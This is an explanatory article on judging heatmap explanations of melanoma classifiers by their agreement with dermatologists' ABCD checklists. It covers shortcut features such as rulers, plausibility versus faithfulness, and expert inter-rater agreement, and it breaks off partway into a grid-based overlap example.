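# Judging medical AI explanations by their match with clinicians' checklists

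## The ABCD rule, attribution maps and shortcut features

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a photograph or scan and returns a score for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a mole is a melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. Most are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of filters. A computer adjusts the filters' settings over thousands of images with known diagnoses until the scores fit those diagnoses. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network applies or can simply read it off its millions of settings. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the score, usually a heatmap over the photograph with the brightest colours on the regions that supposedly affected the score most.

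People judging such an explanation tend to compare it with what a doctor would have examined. Dermatologists check a suspicious mole's symmetry, edge and number of colours. A network can produce a heatmap that highlights the ragged edge of a melanoma even when its score depends largely on something else in the photograph, such as a ruler or a pen mark. Because the heatmap matches what a dermatologist would check, the explanation would still seem right, and the network would seem to have learned some dermatology.

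### Two checklists with the same letters

Early detection matters in melanoma because five-year survival is 98.4% at the early stage and 22.5% once the cancer has spread, according to *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry*. The paper traces the best-known checklist to a New York University group, which in 1985 proposed four letters, ABCD, that physicians, novice dermatologists and lay people could all remember. The American Academy of Dermatology (AAD) now teaches five. In AAD's *What to look for*, A is asymmetry (one half of the spot is unlike the other), B is a border that is irregular, scalloped or poorly defined, and C is colour that varies from one area to the next. D is diameter, usually above 6 millimetres at diagnosis, though melanomas can be smaller. E is evolving, meaning that the spot is changing or looks different from the rest. This public rule has no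 score, and anyone who finds one of the signs should see a dermatologist.

Dermatologists also have a second ABCD rule, for use with a dermatoscope, a hand-held lit magnifier that enlarges the skin about ten times. Here D stands for differential structures, the small patterns of pigment that the magnifier brings out, and has nothing to do with diameter. Stolz, Riemann and colleagues (1994), in *ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, started from 31 features of 62 benign moles and 95 early melanomas. A statistical analysis left them with four features and a weight for each:

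$$\text{score} = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D$$

| Letter | What the examiner counts | Points | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Axes, of two at right angles, across which the lesion is asymmetric | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.6 |
| B | Eighths of the rim where the pigment pattern stops abruptly | 0 to 8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| C | Colours present: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1 to 6 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
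| D | Structures present: network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules, streaks | 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The ABCD rule gives a total score from 1.0 to 8.9. In *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994) tested the rule on 172 pigmented lesions before surgeons removed them and pathologists settled the diagnosis. Counting scores above 5.45 as melanoma correctly classified 64 of the 69 melanomas and 93 of the 103 benign moles. Earlier work on stored images had shown that a score between 4.75 and 5.45 could not rule out early melanoma, so lesions in that range count as suspicious and removal is advised. The new patients' results supported this, since the five melanomas that the 5.45 threshold missed all scored above 4.75.

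One of the melanomas that Nachbar and colleagues photographed was asymmetric on both axes, had an abrupt edge in four of the eight segments, and showed four colours and four structures. So A = 2 and B, C and D are each 4, and the score is 2.6 + 0.4 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.0, well into the malignant range. (The rule is a guide and no more: at least one benign mole in the same study also reached 7.0.)

The border contributed 0.4 of those 7.0 points. Even at its maximum it adds only 0.8, little more than the gap between the two cut-offs. Nachbar and colleagues show a benign mole with an abrupt edge all the way round that scores 3.3, and a melanoma with no abrupt edge that scores 7.6. Asymmetry has the largest weight, and *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* gives the supporting figures from the study by Stolz and colleagues, in which 96%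 of the melanomas were asymmetric on both axes, compared with 24% of the benign lesions. A heatmap that highlights the border therefore highlights the sign that matters least in the dermoscopic rule.

The two Bs also have different meanings that nearly contradict each other. A poorly defined edge is a warning sign in the public rule, while a sharp edge adds points in the dermoscopic rule. A reader told that an explanation "agrees with the ABCD rule" therefore needs to know which rule the evaluators used, and often they used a blend. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists grade dermoscopic photographs for asymmetry, border irregularity and colour, roughly the first three letters of the public rule. They left out diameter because most of the photographs had no scale, and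 evolution because each photograph showed the lesion at a single moment. A classifier given one such photograph lacks the same information.

### From photograph to heatmap

The technical name for the heatmap is attribution map, or saliency map. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) describes it as an image the size of the input in which each pixel has a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. The many methods for computing that score measure somewhat different things.

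Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, one of the most common attribution methods in medical imaging. It first runs the photograph through the network as usual. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, one for each filter in that layer. A grid has high numbers where its filter's pattern occurs in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise because its filters respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of objects, while its grids still preserve position, which later layers lose.

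Next the user picks a class $c$, say melanoma, and takes the network's raw score for it, $y^c$, before the final conversion into probabilities. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradient of that score for every cell of every grid. The gradient is the amount by which the melanoma score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging it over all $Z$ cells of grid $k$ gives one weight for the whole grid:

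$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive weight means that more of pattern $k$ pushes the score towards melanoma, and a negative weight means that it pushes away. The method then multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

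Grad-CAM produces a single grid of values, which software stretches to the size of the photograph and colours in. For VGG, the network used in many of the original experiments, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth contours in published Grad-CAM pictures come from the stretching. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so a region that counted against melanoma looks the same as one that did not count at all.

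In a made-up case with two filters, filter 1 has a weight of 0.5 and filter 2 a weight of −0.2. At a cell on the rim of the lesion, the two grids hold 3 and 1, so the total is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and the rim lights up. At a cell in the middle, they hold 0 and 4, so the total is −0.8 and the middle stays dark.

After this calculation, all that remains of the rim is a position and the number 1.3. The sum discards which filter supplied the 1.3, and the calculation never recorded what pattern that filter responds to. The pattern could be an abrupt stop in the pigment, a bluish tint, the contrast between dark mole and pale skin, or ink from the surgeon's pen along the edge. All of these would give the same bright rim. An attribution map shows which part of the image influenced the result, but not which feature in that part was responsible. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this with a picture of a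 cat. Their map located the animal easily, but was too coarse to show why the network had called it a tiger cat in particular. They therefore multiplied the map by a finer, pixel-level one that brings out stripes and ears. This narrows down the location considerably, but a person still has to look there and guess the feature.

Three older or simpler recipes turn up often enough that an evaluator should be able to tell them apart.

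A gradient map takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel of the photograph, without using grids, so a tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. The version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) keeps only the size of the derivative, and for a colour photograph only the largest of the red, green and blue values. The map therefore doesn't show whether a pixel should become lighter or darker to raise the score, or in which colour, which is a limitation when colour is one of the signs on the checklist.

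Occlusion maps need no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct answer at each position. The important places are those where covering them lowers this probability. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball".

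LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also covers parts of the image, but many at a time. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining similar pixels, and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are present, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The patches with the largest coefficients become the explanation, which therefore depends on how the photograph was divided. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which used skin lesions among its examples, found that noise in the image can greatly change the patches and therefore the areas LIME marks as relevant. It let users draw the patches by hand to address this.

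Ribeiro and colleagues point out a limit of their own method. If a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. Similarly, a heatmap can display only locations, so it cannot show that a model relies on a colour cast from one clinic's camera, which has no location. Some part of the heatmap will still normally be brightest, and that part may well be the lesion.

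### Why a ruler can predict cancer

A network may pick up a cue like this because training favors any feature that separates the labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The word also refers to the feature such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere.

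In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners. It had learned position and ignored shape, because both identified the objects equally well in the training pictures and the network had no basis for favoring shape.

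The standard example of a shortcut feature in dermatology is the ruler. Clinicians put a small adhesive ruler beside a lesion to record its size. Attia and Mukherjee explain that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture is a sign that a doctor was suspicious. Attia and Mukherjee offer this as background and did not count rulers to establish it, but invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism.

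A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of melanomas. The staff put a ruler beside 60 of the melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless moles. Melanomas then make up 40% of the 150 photographs with a ruler and just under 5% of the 850 without one. A network that had learned nothing about skin could sort these patients into high and low risk by finding rulers. At a second clinic, where a nurse measures every mole, the ruler is in every picture and carries no information, but the network would raise its score for everyone. At a third clinic, which has no rulers, it would lower its score for everyone, including the people with melanoma.

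The usual way of testing a classifier would miss this. Developers set aside a random part of their photographs, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. If all the photographs come from the first clinic, rulers appear in the same places in the test and training sets, so the ruler-finder scores well. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that as long as the test data resemble the training data, nobody can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. They cite a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that performed well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token that staff place on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

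The ruler and the token are artefacts, meaning they come from how the image was taken. Attia and Mukherjee list another for dermoscopy, the dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves in the frame. Their shape differs between devices and therefore between clinics, so a network can use it to identify the clinic. But an artefact becomes a shortcut only if it correlates with the diagnosis. If rulers appear equally often beside melanomas and harmless moles, a network can't use them to tell the two apart. Some shortcuts are not artefacts but features of the patient, such as the tone of the healthy skin around a lesion. If one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin in the dataset, a network can use skin tone to predict it.

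A network's score can also depend partly on the irregular border and partly on the ruler, in proportions that vary from one photograph to the next. Finding out how strongly real classifiers depend on such things requires experiments.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A bright border on a heatmap can be good news in two senses, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", which for a heatmap means whether it agrees with what an expert expects. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model", or whether the heatmap correctly shows what the model used. The paper is about software that processes language, but the distinction applies unchanged to heatmaps.

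An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component, trained on reasons that people wrote, that generates reasons for each decision. The reasons will sound sensible because the component was trained to produce sensible-sounding reasons, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its decision. An explanation is faithful but implausible when a heatmap highlights a ruler and the network did depend on the ruler. A dermatologist would call that explanation absurd, but it is correct, and about the most useful thing a developer could learn before putting the classifier into a clinic. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the dangerous ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the grounds, and they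 suggest that this may be the worst case.

On Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, asking experts whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because the experts do not know what the model used. If they did, they would not need an explanation. They can only report whether the explanation fits their own idea of how to make the diagnosis, which is plausibility. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Expert approval cannot answer that question either. Heatmaps make it easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness because they need so much interpretation. Defresne, Coutier and colleagues, who develop a commercial skin classifier, warn in *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions* that heatmaps are prone to confirmation bias and cherry-picking.

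In a study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, two dermatologists took 100 melanomas that a network had classified correctly and graded each lesion for asymmetry, border and colour. They then graded heatmaps from five methods on the same three signs. The two sets of grades agreed fully or partly in 93.6% of cases for Grad-CAM and 84.6% for Score-CAM, a related method. The network and the lesions were the same throughout, so this difference is due to the methods and is not evidence about the network. To grade a heatmap for asymmetry, the dermatologists divided it into quarters and judged whether the quarters looked alike, so a lopsided heatmap on a lopsided mole counted as agreement regardless of what had made the heatmap lopsided. Another program had also removed most of the background before classification, which left little room for bright areas outside the lesion. The heatmaps did well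 on plausibility, which is all these grades measure.

Suppose a network gives the melanoma that scored 7.0 a high probability of cancer, and the Grad-CAM map shows a bright band along the irregular part of the border. Two dermatologists approve of the map. An evaluator still needs to test for reliance, the dependence of the model's output on a feature. This requires changing the feature and observing the output, in this case by smoothing the border in the image and checking whether the predicted probability falls.

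## What a match between explanation and checklist can show

The two dermatologists who approved the bright rim showed that the map agrees with their own view of the mole. Evaluators often treat this agreement as evidence for three other claims: that the network predicts well, that its score relies on signs of the disease, such as the irregular border, and that the map is faithful to how the network computes that score. The network's accuracy on patients from other clinics can show the first.

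Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) describe the gap between agreement and faithfulness statistically in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). For a given map, plausibility depends on the experts and faithfulness depends on the network, so knowing one score does not help to predict the other.

Four hypothetical networks illustrate this. Each has a map with a bright band along the rim of the same melanoma, and dermatologists approve of all four maps.

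| What the score depends on | Where the map comes from | Relies on a disease sign? | Faithful map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The irregular border | The network's gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Ink along the border | The network's gradients | No | Yes, as to location |
| A ruler beside the mole | Contrast in the photograph | No | No |
| The irregular border | Contrast in the photograph | Yes | Only by luck |

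All four could also be very accurate at the clinic that supplied their training photographs.

A real model's agreement score can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the products themselves are a faithful map of each pixel's contribution. The maps scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which measures how often the map's highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Wang and Wang then raised the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, because every digit's total rose equally, but the map's highest pixel was now always in the corner, so the Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

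The example is somewhat artificial, because the corner pixel adds to every digit's total but never affects which total is highest. A map of why the answer was 7 and not 1 would not highlight it. Still, a score that can drop from perfect to zero while every prediction stays the same does not measure how well the model predicts.

### How a match can hide a shortcut

The simplest case is a shortcut in the same region as the sign, such as ink along the mole's rim. The same thing happens when a large mole reaches the edge of the frame and the dark corner from the dermatoscope touches its border. A single Grad-CAM cell can easily cover both the shortcut and the sign, so asking the experts to mark the border more carefully would not help much, and the ink overlaps the border completely. To tell which one the model uses, an evaluator has to change either the shortcut or the sign while leaving the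 other alone.

A network can also use both the sign and the shortcut while the map shows only the sign. Suppose an irregular border adds 0.30 to a melanoma score and a ruler adds 0.40. The heatmap spreads the border's contribution over three cells, at 0.10 each, and the ruler's over eight cells, at 0.05 each. If the software colours only cells above 60% of the maximum, the cut-off is 0.06 and the ruler is left uncoloured, although it contributed more to the score. The effect of a missing object is even harder to display, because if the network lowers its score when there is no ruler, the image has no ruler pixels to colour.

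*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a subtler version for software that classifies text in two steps. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor gives a verdict from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation, and they are faithful by the usual definition because the predictor receives nothing else. In a made-up film review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to go with bad reviews. It has also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason. So it reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes the predictor the word "disappointed", which leads to the same verdict. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, even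 though the highlighted word looks like a reasonable explanation.

Some maps match the checklist because they follow visible edges, regardless of what the network computes. A dark mole on pale skin has its strongest contrast at the border, which is also where a dermatologist following the checklist looks. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector would score well in the Pointing Game even though it doesn't use the network at all. Several popular attribution methods are nearly as independent of the network, since their maps change little when its weights change.

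Finally, the reader may supply the reason for a highlighted region. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells bees from flies. Someone looking at its heatmap has to guess which feature in the bright area mattered and then think of a rule by which that feature means "bee". If the bright area covers a feature people use themselves to tell the two apart, they do both from what they already know, and the explanation seems complete.

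*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) draws a useful distinction between evidence, the numbers taken from the model, and interpretation, the meaning a person gives them. It treats an interpretation as a hypothesis to test. For the melanoma, the bright rim is evidence, and "the network responded to the irregular border" is one interpretation. The network might instead have responded to the length of the rim, which grows with the size of the mole in the picture and so depends partly on how close the camera was.

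A person who judges an explanation by reading its highlighted words can also overlook information in the positions of those words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. For one two-step system, it predicted the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the system itself used the positions.

### How far a match should change an evaluator's mind

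These mechanisms all make matches more common among networks that rely on shortcuts, and the value of a match depends on how common they are. Call a network sound if it relies on signs of the disease. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a network is sound after its map has matched the checklist:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shortcut})}$$

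The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often sound networks and shortcut networks produce a match. If it equals 1, a match is no evidence of which kind a network is.

In a hypothetical group of 100 networks, 50 are sound and 50 rely on shortcuts. Maps match the checklist for 90% of the sound networks (45) and 80% of the shortcut networks (40), so 45 of the 85 networks with a match are sound. A match therefore raises the probability that a network is sound only from 50% to about 53%, even though most sound networks match.

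A better test might pass 90% of sound networks and only 10% of shortcut networks. For example, researchers could alter the border and the ruler separately and check which change affects the score.

| Test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a sound network after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map matches the checklist (90% and 80%) | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Better test (90% and 10%) | 9 | 90% | 10% |

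Both tests pass the same share of sound networks, so the whole difference between them comes from how often shortcut networks pass. An evaluation that reports only how well a good classifier's maps agree with dermatologists leaves this out.

Adding more photographs does not fix this, because matches from one network are far from independent. A map that follows edges will match on the twentieth mole for the same reason that it matched on the first, so a hundred matches may provide little more evidence than one. If the matches were independent, ten would multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times and bring the probability to 76%, and twenty would bring it to 91%.

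The 80% is made up, and the real figure will differ between classifiers and mapping methods. There is some evidence on a related question, whether plausible maps go with correct predictions. Jin and colleagues report that their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks found no statistically significant difference in the plausibility of the maps between correct and incorrect predictions. In another study, on grading brain tumours from MRI scans, they tested 16 methods and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the decision. These studies compare predictions by one network rather than sound networks with shortcut networks, but they suggest that a likelihood ratio close to 1 is realistic for a doctor deciding whether to believe a particular prediction.

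### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the invented group, a mismatch is more informative than a match. A mismatch lowers the probability that a network is sound from 50% to 33%, while a match raises it only to 53%. Mismatches are fairly rare in both halves of the group, but they are twice as common among the shortcut networks.

The best-known medical example has nothing to do with images. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random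 patient who survived.)

The researchers had also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This contradicts what doctors know, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this rule would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

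The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they could have corrected the asthma problem, but they were worried because they had no way of finding similar problems, for example if pregnant women also had better outcomes because doctors treated them aggressively.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a type of model that people can inspect because it adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw such a term.

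The same model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that rises with kidney damage among other things, agrees with medical knowledge in showing low risk below 30 and higher risk from 50 to 200. But the dataset records a zero when nobody ran the test or when staff assumed a normal result, and the model assigns those patients a reduced risk too. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. Part of the curve therefore reflects a doctor's impression of the patient, as a ruler beside a mole does, and someone who checked only whether high values raised the risk would have approved the curve without noticing this.

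The asthma term was strong evidence because the curves are the model itself. There was no separate explanation that could have been wrong, so the fault had to lie in the model or in how the hospital planned to use it. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the original model as correct for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under normal care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

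A mismatch between a heatmap and the checklist can come from a flaw in the model or in the method that produced the heatmap. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats an explanation that is faithful but implausible as evidence of a problem with the model, but an evaluator seldom knows whether a heatmap is faithful. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that people cannot confidently tell which of the two flaws produced a surprising heatmap. A reasonable-looking heatmap is similarly ambiguous, since the model and the method could both be sound or both be flawed. A heatmap that highlights a ruler in the image is therefore a reason to test whether the model's score changes when the ruler is removed. If it does, the developer has found a shortcut. If the highlighted region contains something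 other than an artefact, the checklist may be incomplete.

### Should plausibility be a criterion?

Researchers disagree about whether to score plausibility at all. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a framework for testing and reporting explanations in medical AI. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Their framework has four criteria in a fixed order. The first is consistency, meaning the map changes little when the image changes slightly. The next three are plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness to clinicians. Testing usefulness requires a study with medical professionals, so screening out poor explanations earlier saves money.

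Lago and colleagues place plausibility before fidelity because an implausible explanation may offer little insight, however closely it is connected to the model. Their own example shows a problem with this order. A classifier separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the scan, and a map correctly highlights that information. Lago and colleagues use this map, which has low plausibility and high fidelity, to argue that evaluators should assess the two independently. In their sequence, however, the map could fail the plausibility step and never reach the fidelity test, and the developer would then discard the one explanation that exposed the fault. The framework lets users set the pass marks, so whether this happens depends on the marks they choose.

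They also tried the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion at a known position. Using a single lesion detector, they compared Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and records the effect, with Eigen CAM, which extracts the main pattern from the feature maps. Ablation CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. Choosing by plausibility would therefore have selected the method with higher fidelity, but two methods on one detector are limited evidence.

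Dembinsky and colleagues, who sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, also include plausibility among seven properties that a good explanation should have. They reason that people find an explanation easier to interpret and accept if it fits their expectations. But they call fidelity the most critical property for trustworthiness, and they warn that scoring maps against human markings penalises a map that truthfully shows a model relying on the wrong things.

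*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) gives plausibility a more practical purpose, letting clinicians verify a model's decisions and spot errors. An odd-looking explanation would warn the doctor that the prediction may be wrong. This works only if explanations look worse when predictions are wrong, and Jin and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that. They also prove that if plausibility has no connection with correctness, a doctor who accepts advice according to its plausibility can't do better, on average, than the more accurate of the doctor and the model. In the simplest case, their combined accuracy is a weighted average of their individual accuracies. If the model is right 85% of the time and the doctor 75%, and the doctor accepts 60% of the advice regardless of whether it is correct, the pair is right 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 75% = 81% of the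 time, which is less often than the model alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal for a different reason. People often explain their decisions to persuade others, but someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, whether or not it was correct. An explanation designed to convince is against that person's interests, especially when the model is wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider this an ethical issue. They think the explanation should make the model's steps clear so the user can decide whether those steps are plausible.

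Wang and Wang call their objection to this measurement "the pitfall of plausibility". If a model relies on the right features, a faithful map scores well and an unfaithful one scores badly, so the measure works. If the model relies on the wrong features, a faithful map scores badly and an unfaithful one could get any score. An evaluator would therefore need to know beforehand that the model is sound, which the evaluation is usually meant to establish.

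They demonstrated the problem with an untrained network, which classified 0.1% of a standard set of photographs correctly. They then altered the photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the same network classified 99.96% correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps looked much less sensible than those of a trained network, even on pictures that both classified correctly. Someone judging the maps by appearance would blame Grad-CAM, but the maps may have accurately represented a network that was using nothing a person could recognise.

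Critics rightly object that a developer who selects methods for plausibility will tend to keep the maps that hide shortcuts, but the defenders are also right that clinicians cannot use an explanation they cannot interpret. Plausibility is also informative when other tests have shown that a network relies on the lesion, because a map that highlights the background is then probably wrong. The sensible course is to test faithfulness first, report plausibility separately, and send implausible maps to the developers for investigation.

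Agreement with a single answer is too narrow a measure even of what experts will accept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which deals with explanations that language models write about their own answers, argues that evaluators should allow for several valid explanations and have specialists in the subject check the measures. The same applies to moles, since one dermatologist may point to the colours in the middle of a melanoma and another to its lopsided outline. Both can be right, but a map that perfectly matches one dermatologist's answer may hardly overlap with the other's.

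## Choosing an expert reference and scoring agreement with it

Before scoring a map, someone has to choose the expert reference it should match. The reference might be one dermatologist's outline of the irregular border, two dermatologists' grades for asymmetry, or the outline of the whole mole. Dermatologists disagree about these references more than an outsider might expect, which limits how high any map can reasonably score.

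### How well dermatologists agree on the signs

For *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (2016), Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues put photographs of 477 pigmented lesions online, 119 of them melanomas, and asked visitors to the International Dermoscopy Society's website to record the signs in each. The 130 participants in the analysis averaged 12 years of dermatology experience, and 121 of them regularly used a dermatoscope. About 12 people graded each lesion. The study used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure agreement between graders. The ICC is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

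| Sign | Agreement (ICC) | Odds of melanoma, compared with lesions without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outline asymmetric on both axes | 0.37 | 3.2 times |
| Pattern asymmetric on both axes | 0.37 | 4.9 times |
| Abrupt border in six of eight segments | 0.16 | 3.3 times |
| Number of colours | 0.36 | 1.4 times for each extra colour |
| Marked disorder of the whole lesion | 0.43 | 6.6 times |

Carrera and colleagues call an ICC below 0.2 poor and one between 0.2 and 0.4 fair. Of the signs in the table, people agreed least on the border, which also adds least to the dermoscopic ABCD score. The odds of melanoma did not rise steadily with the border grade. They were 3.3 times as high with an abrupt edge in six segments, but only 1.9 times as high with an abrupt edge all the way round.

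Agreement may be better in a clinic, because the study's participants could skip the tutorials and used different screens, and the set contained few obviously harmless moles. But there is little other evidence. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five observers grade 200 photographs, and they note that in most earlier studies each observer graded fewer than 50.

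It is also doubtful that dermatologists diagnose by checklist at all. Half the participants in the online study preferred pattern analysis (judging the lesion as a whole), and only 14.6% preferred the ABCD rule. In *First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (2005), 135 dermatologists recorded their immediate impressions of 4,036 moles and melanomas that surgeons removed. Their ability to tell the two apart depended on the overall pattern, knowing that the spot had recently changed, and the "ugly duckling sign", meaning the spot looked unlike the patient's other moles. The ABCD signs did not seem to play a major role, separately or together.

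This causes two problems for a checklist reference. First, the photograph doesn't show the patient's other moles or the recent change, so a heatmap on it can't highlight them. Second, as Carrera and colleagues point out, experts may diagnose from an overall impression and then look for signs that fit. A dermatologist grading a known melanoma for border irregularity may find some because they already know the diagnosis.

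An attribution map shows locations, so an evaluator also needs to know whether experts agree on where a sign is. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, collected 248 photographs that experts had chosen as especially clear examples of 31 dermoscopic features. Software divided each photograph into about 1,000 small patches, and five experts independently marked the patches that contained each feature. For 14 of the 31 features, they agreed well on whether the feature was present. They agreed much less on location, disagreeing on 81.5% of the patches that any of them had marked. Agreement on location was highest for the typical pigment network, a regular brown mesh, where all five experts agreed on 36% of the patches. For ten features, the five experts never all marked the same patch.

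Experts also sometimes gave different names to the same area. Where one expert marked a "cobblestone pattern" and another marked "regular globules", the two areas overlapped with an average Dice score of 0.87. A heatmap doesn't name the regions it highlights, so a score based on position would count this as close agreement.

The choice of agreement statistic also matters. For peppering, a scatter of fine grey dots, Liopyris and colleagues report 92% agreement on presence, a kappa of −0.04 and a Gwet's AC of 0.91. Both statistics subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide the result by the largest value it could take, but they estimate chance differently. Suppose two readers each find peppering in 96 of 100 photographs and disagree on 8. Kappa puts chance agreement at 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3%, slightly above the 92% observed, so the result is just below zero. Gwet's AC puts it at 2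 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%, which gives 0.91. When nearly every photograph has the sign, as in a set made up only of melanomas, kappa can be near zero even though the readers agree well. Raw agreement can instead be misleadingly high, since two readers who said "present" every time would reach 100%.

A reference should come from several experts who mark the photographs independently, before they see any map. The evaluator should keep each expert's marks separate and report how well the experts agree with one another, because a map can hardly be expected to agree with them more closely than they agree among themselves.

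### Overlap scores on a small grid

In a made-up example, a photograph is divided into 16 cells. The mole covers B1 to B3 and C1 to C3, and a ruler covers D3 and D4. The numbers are a map's attribution values, scaled to total 100. A dermatologist has marked the four cells in bold as the irregular part of the mole.

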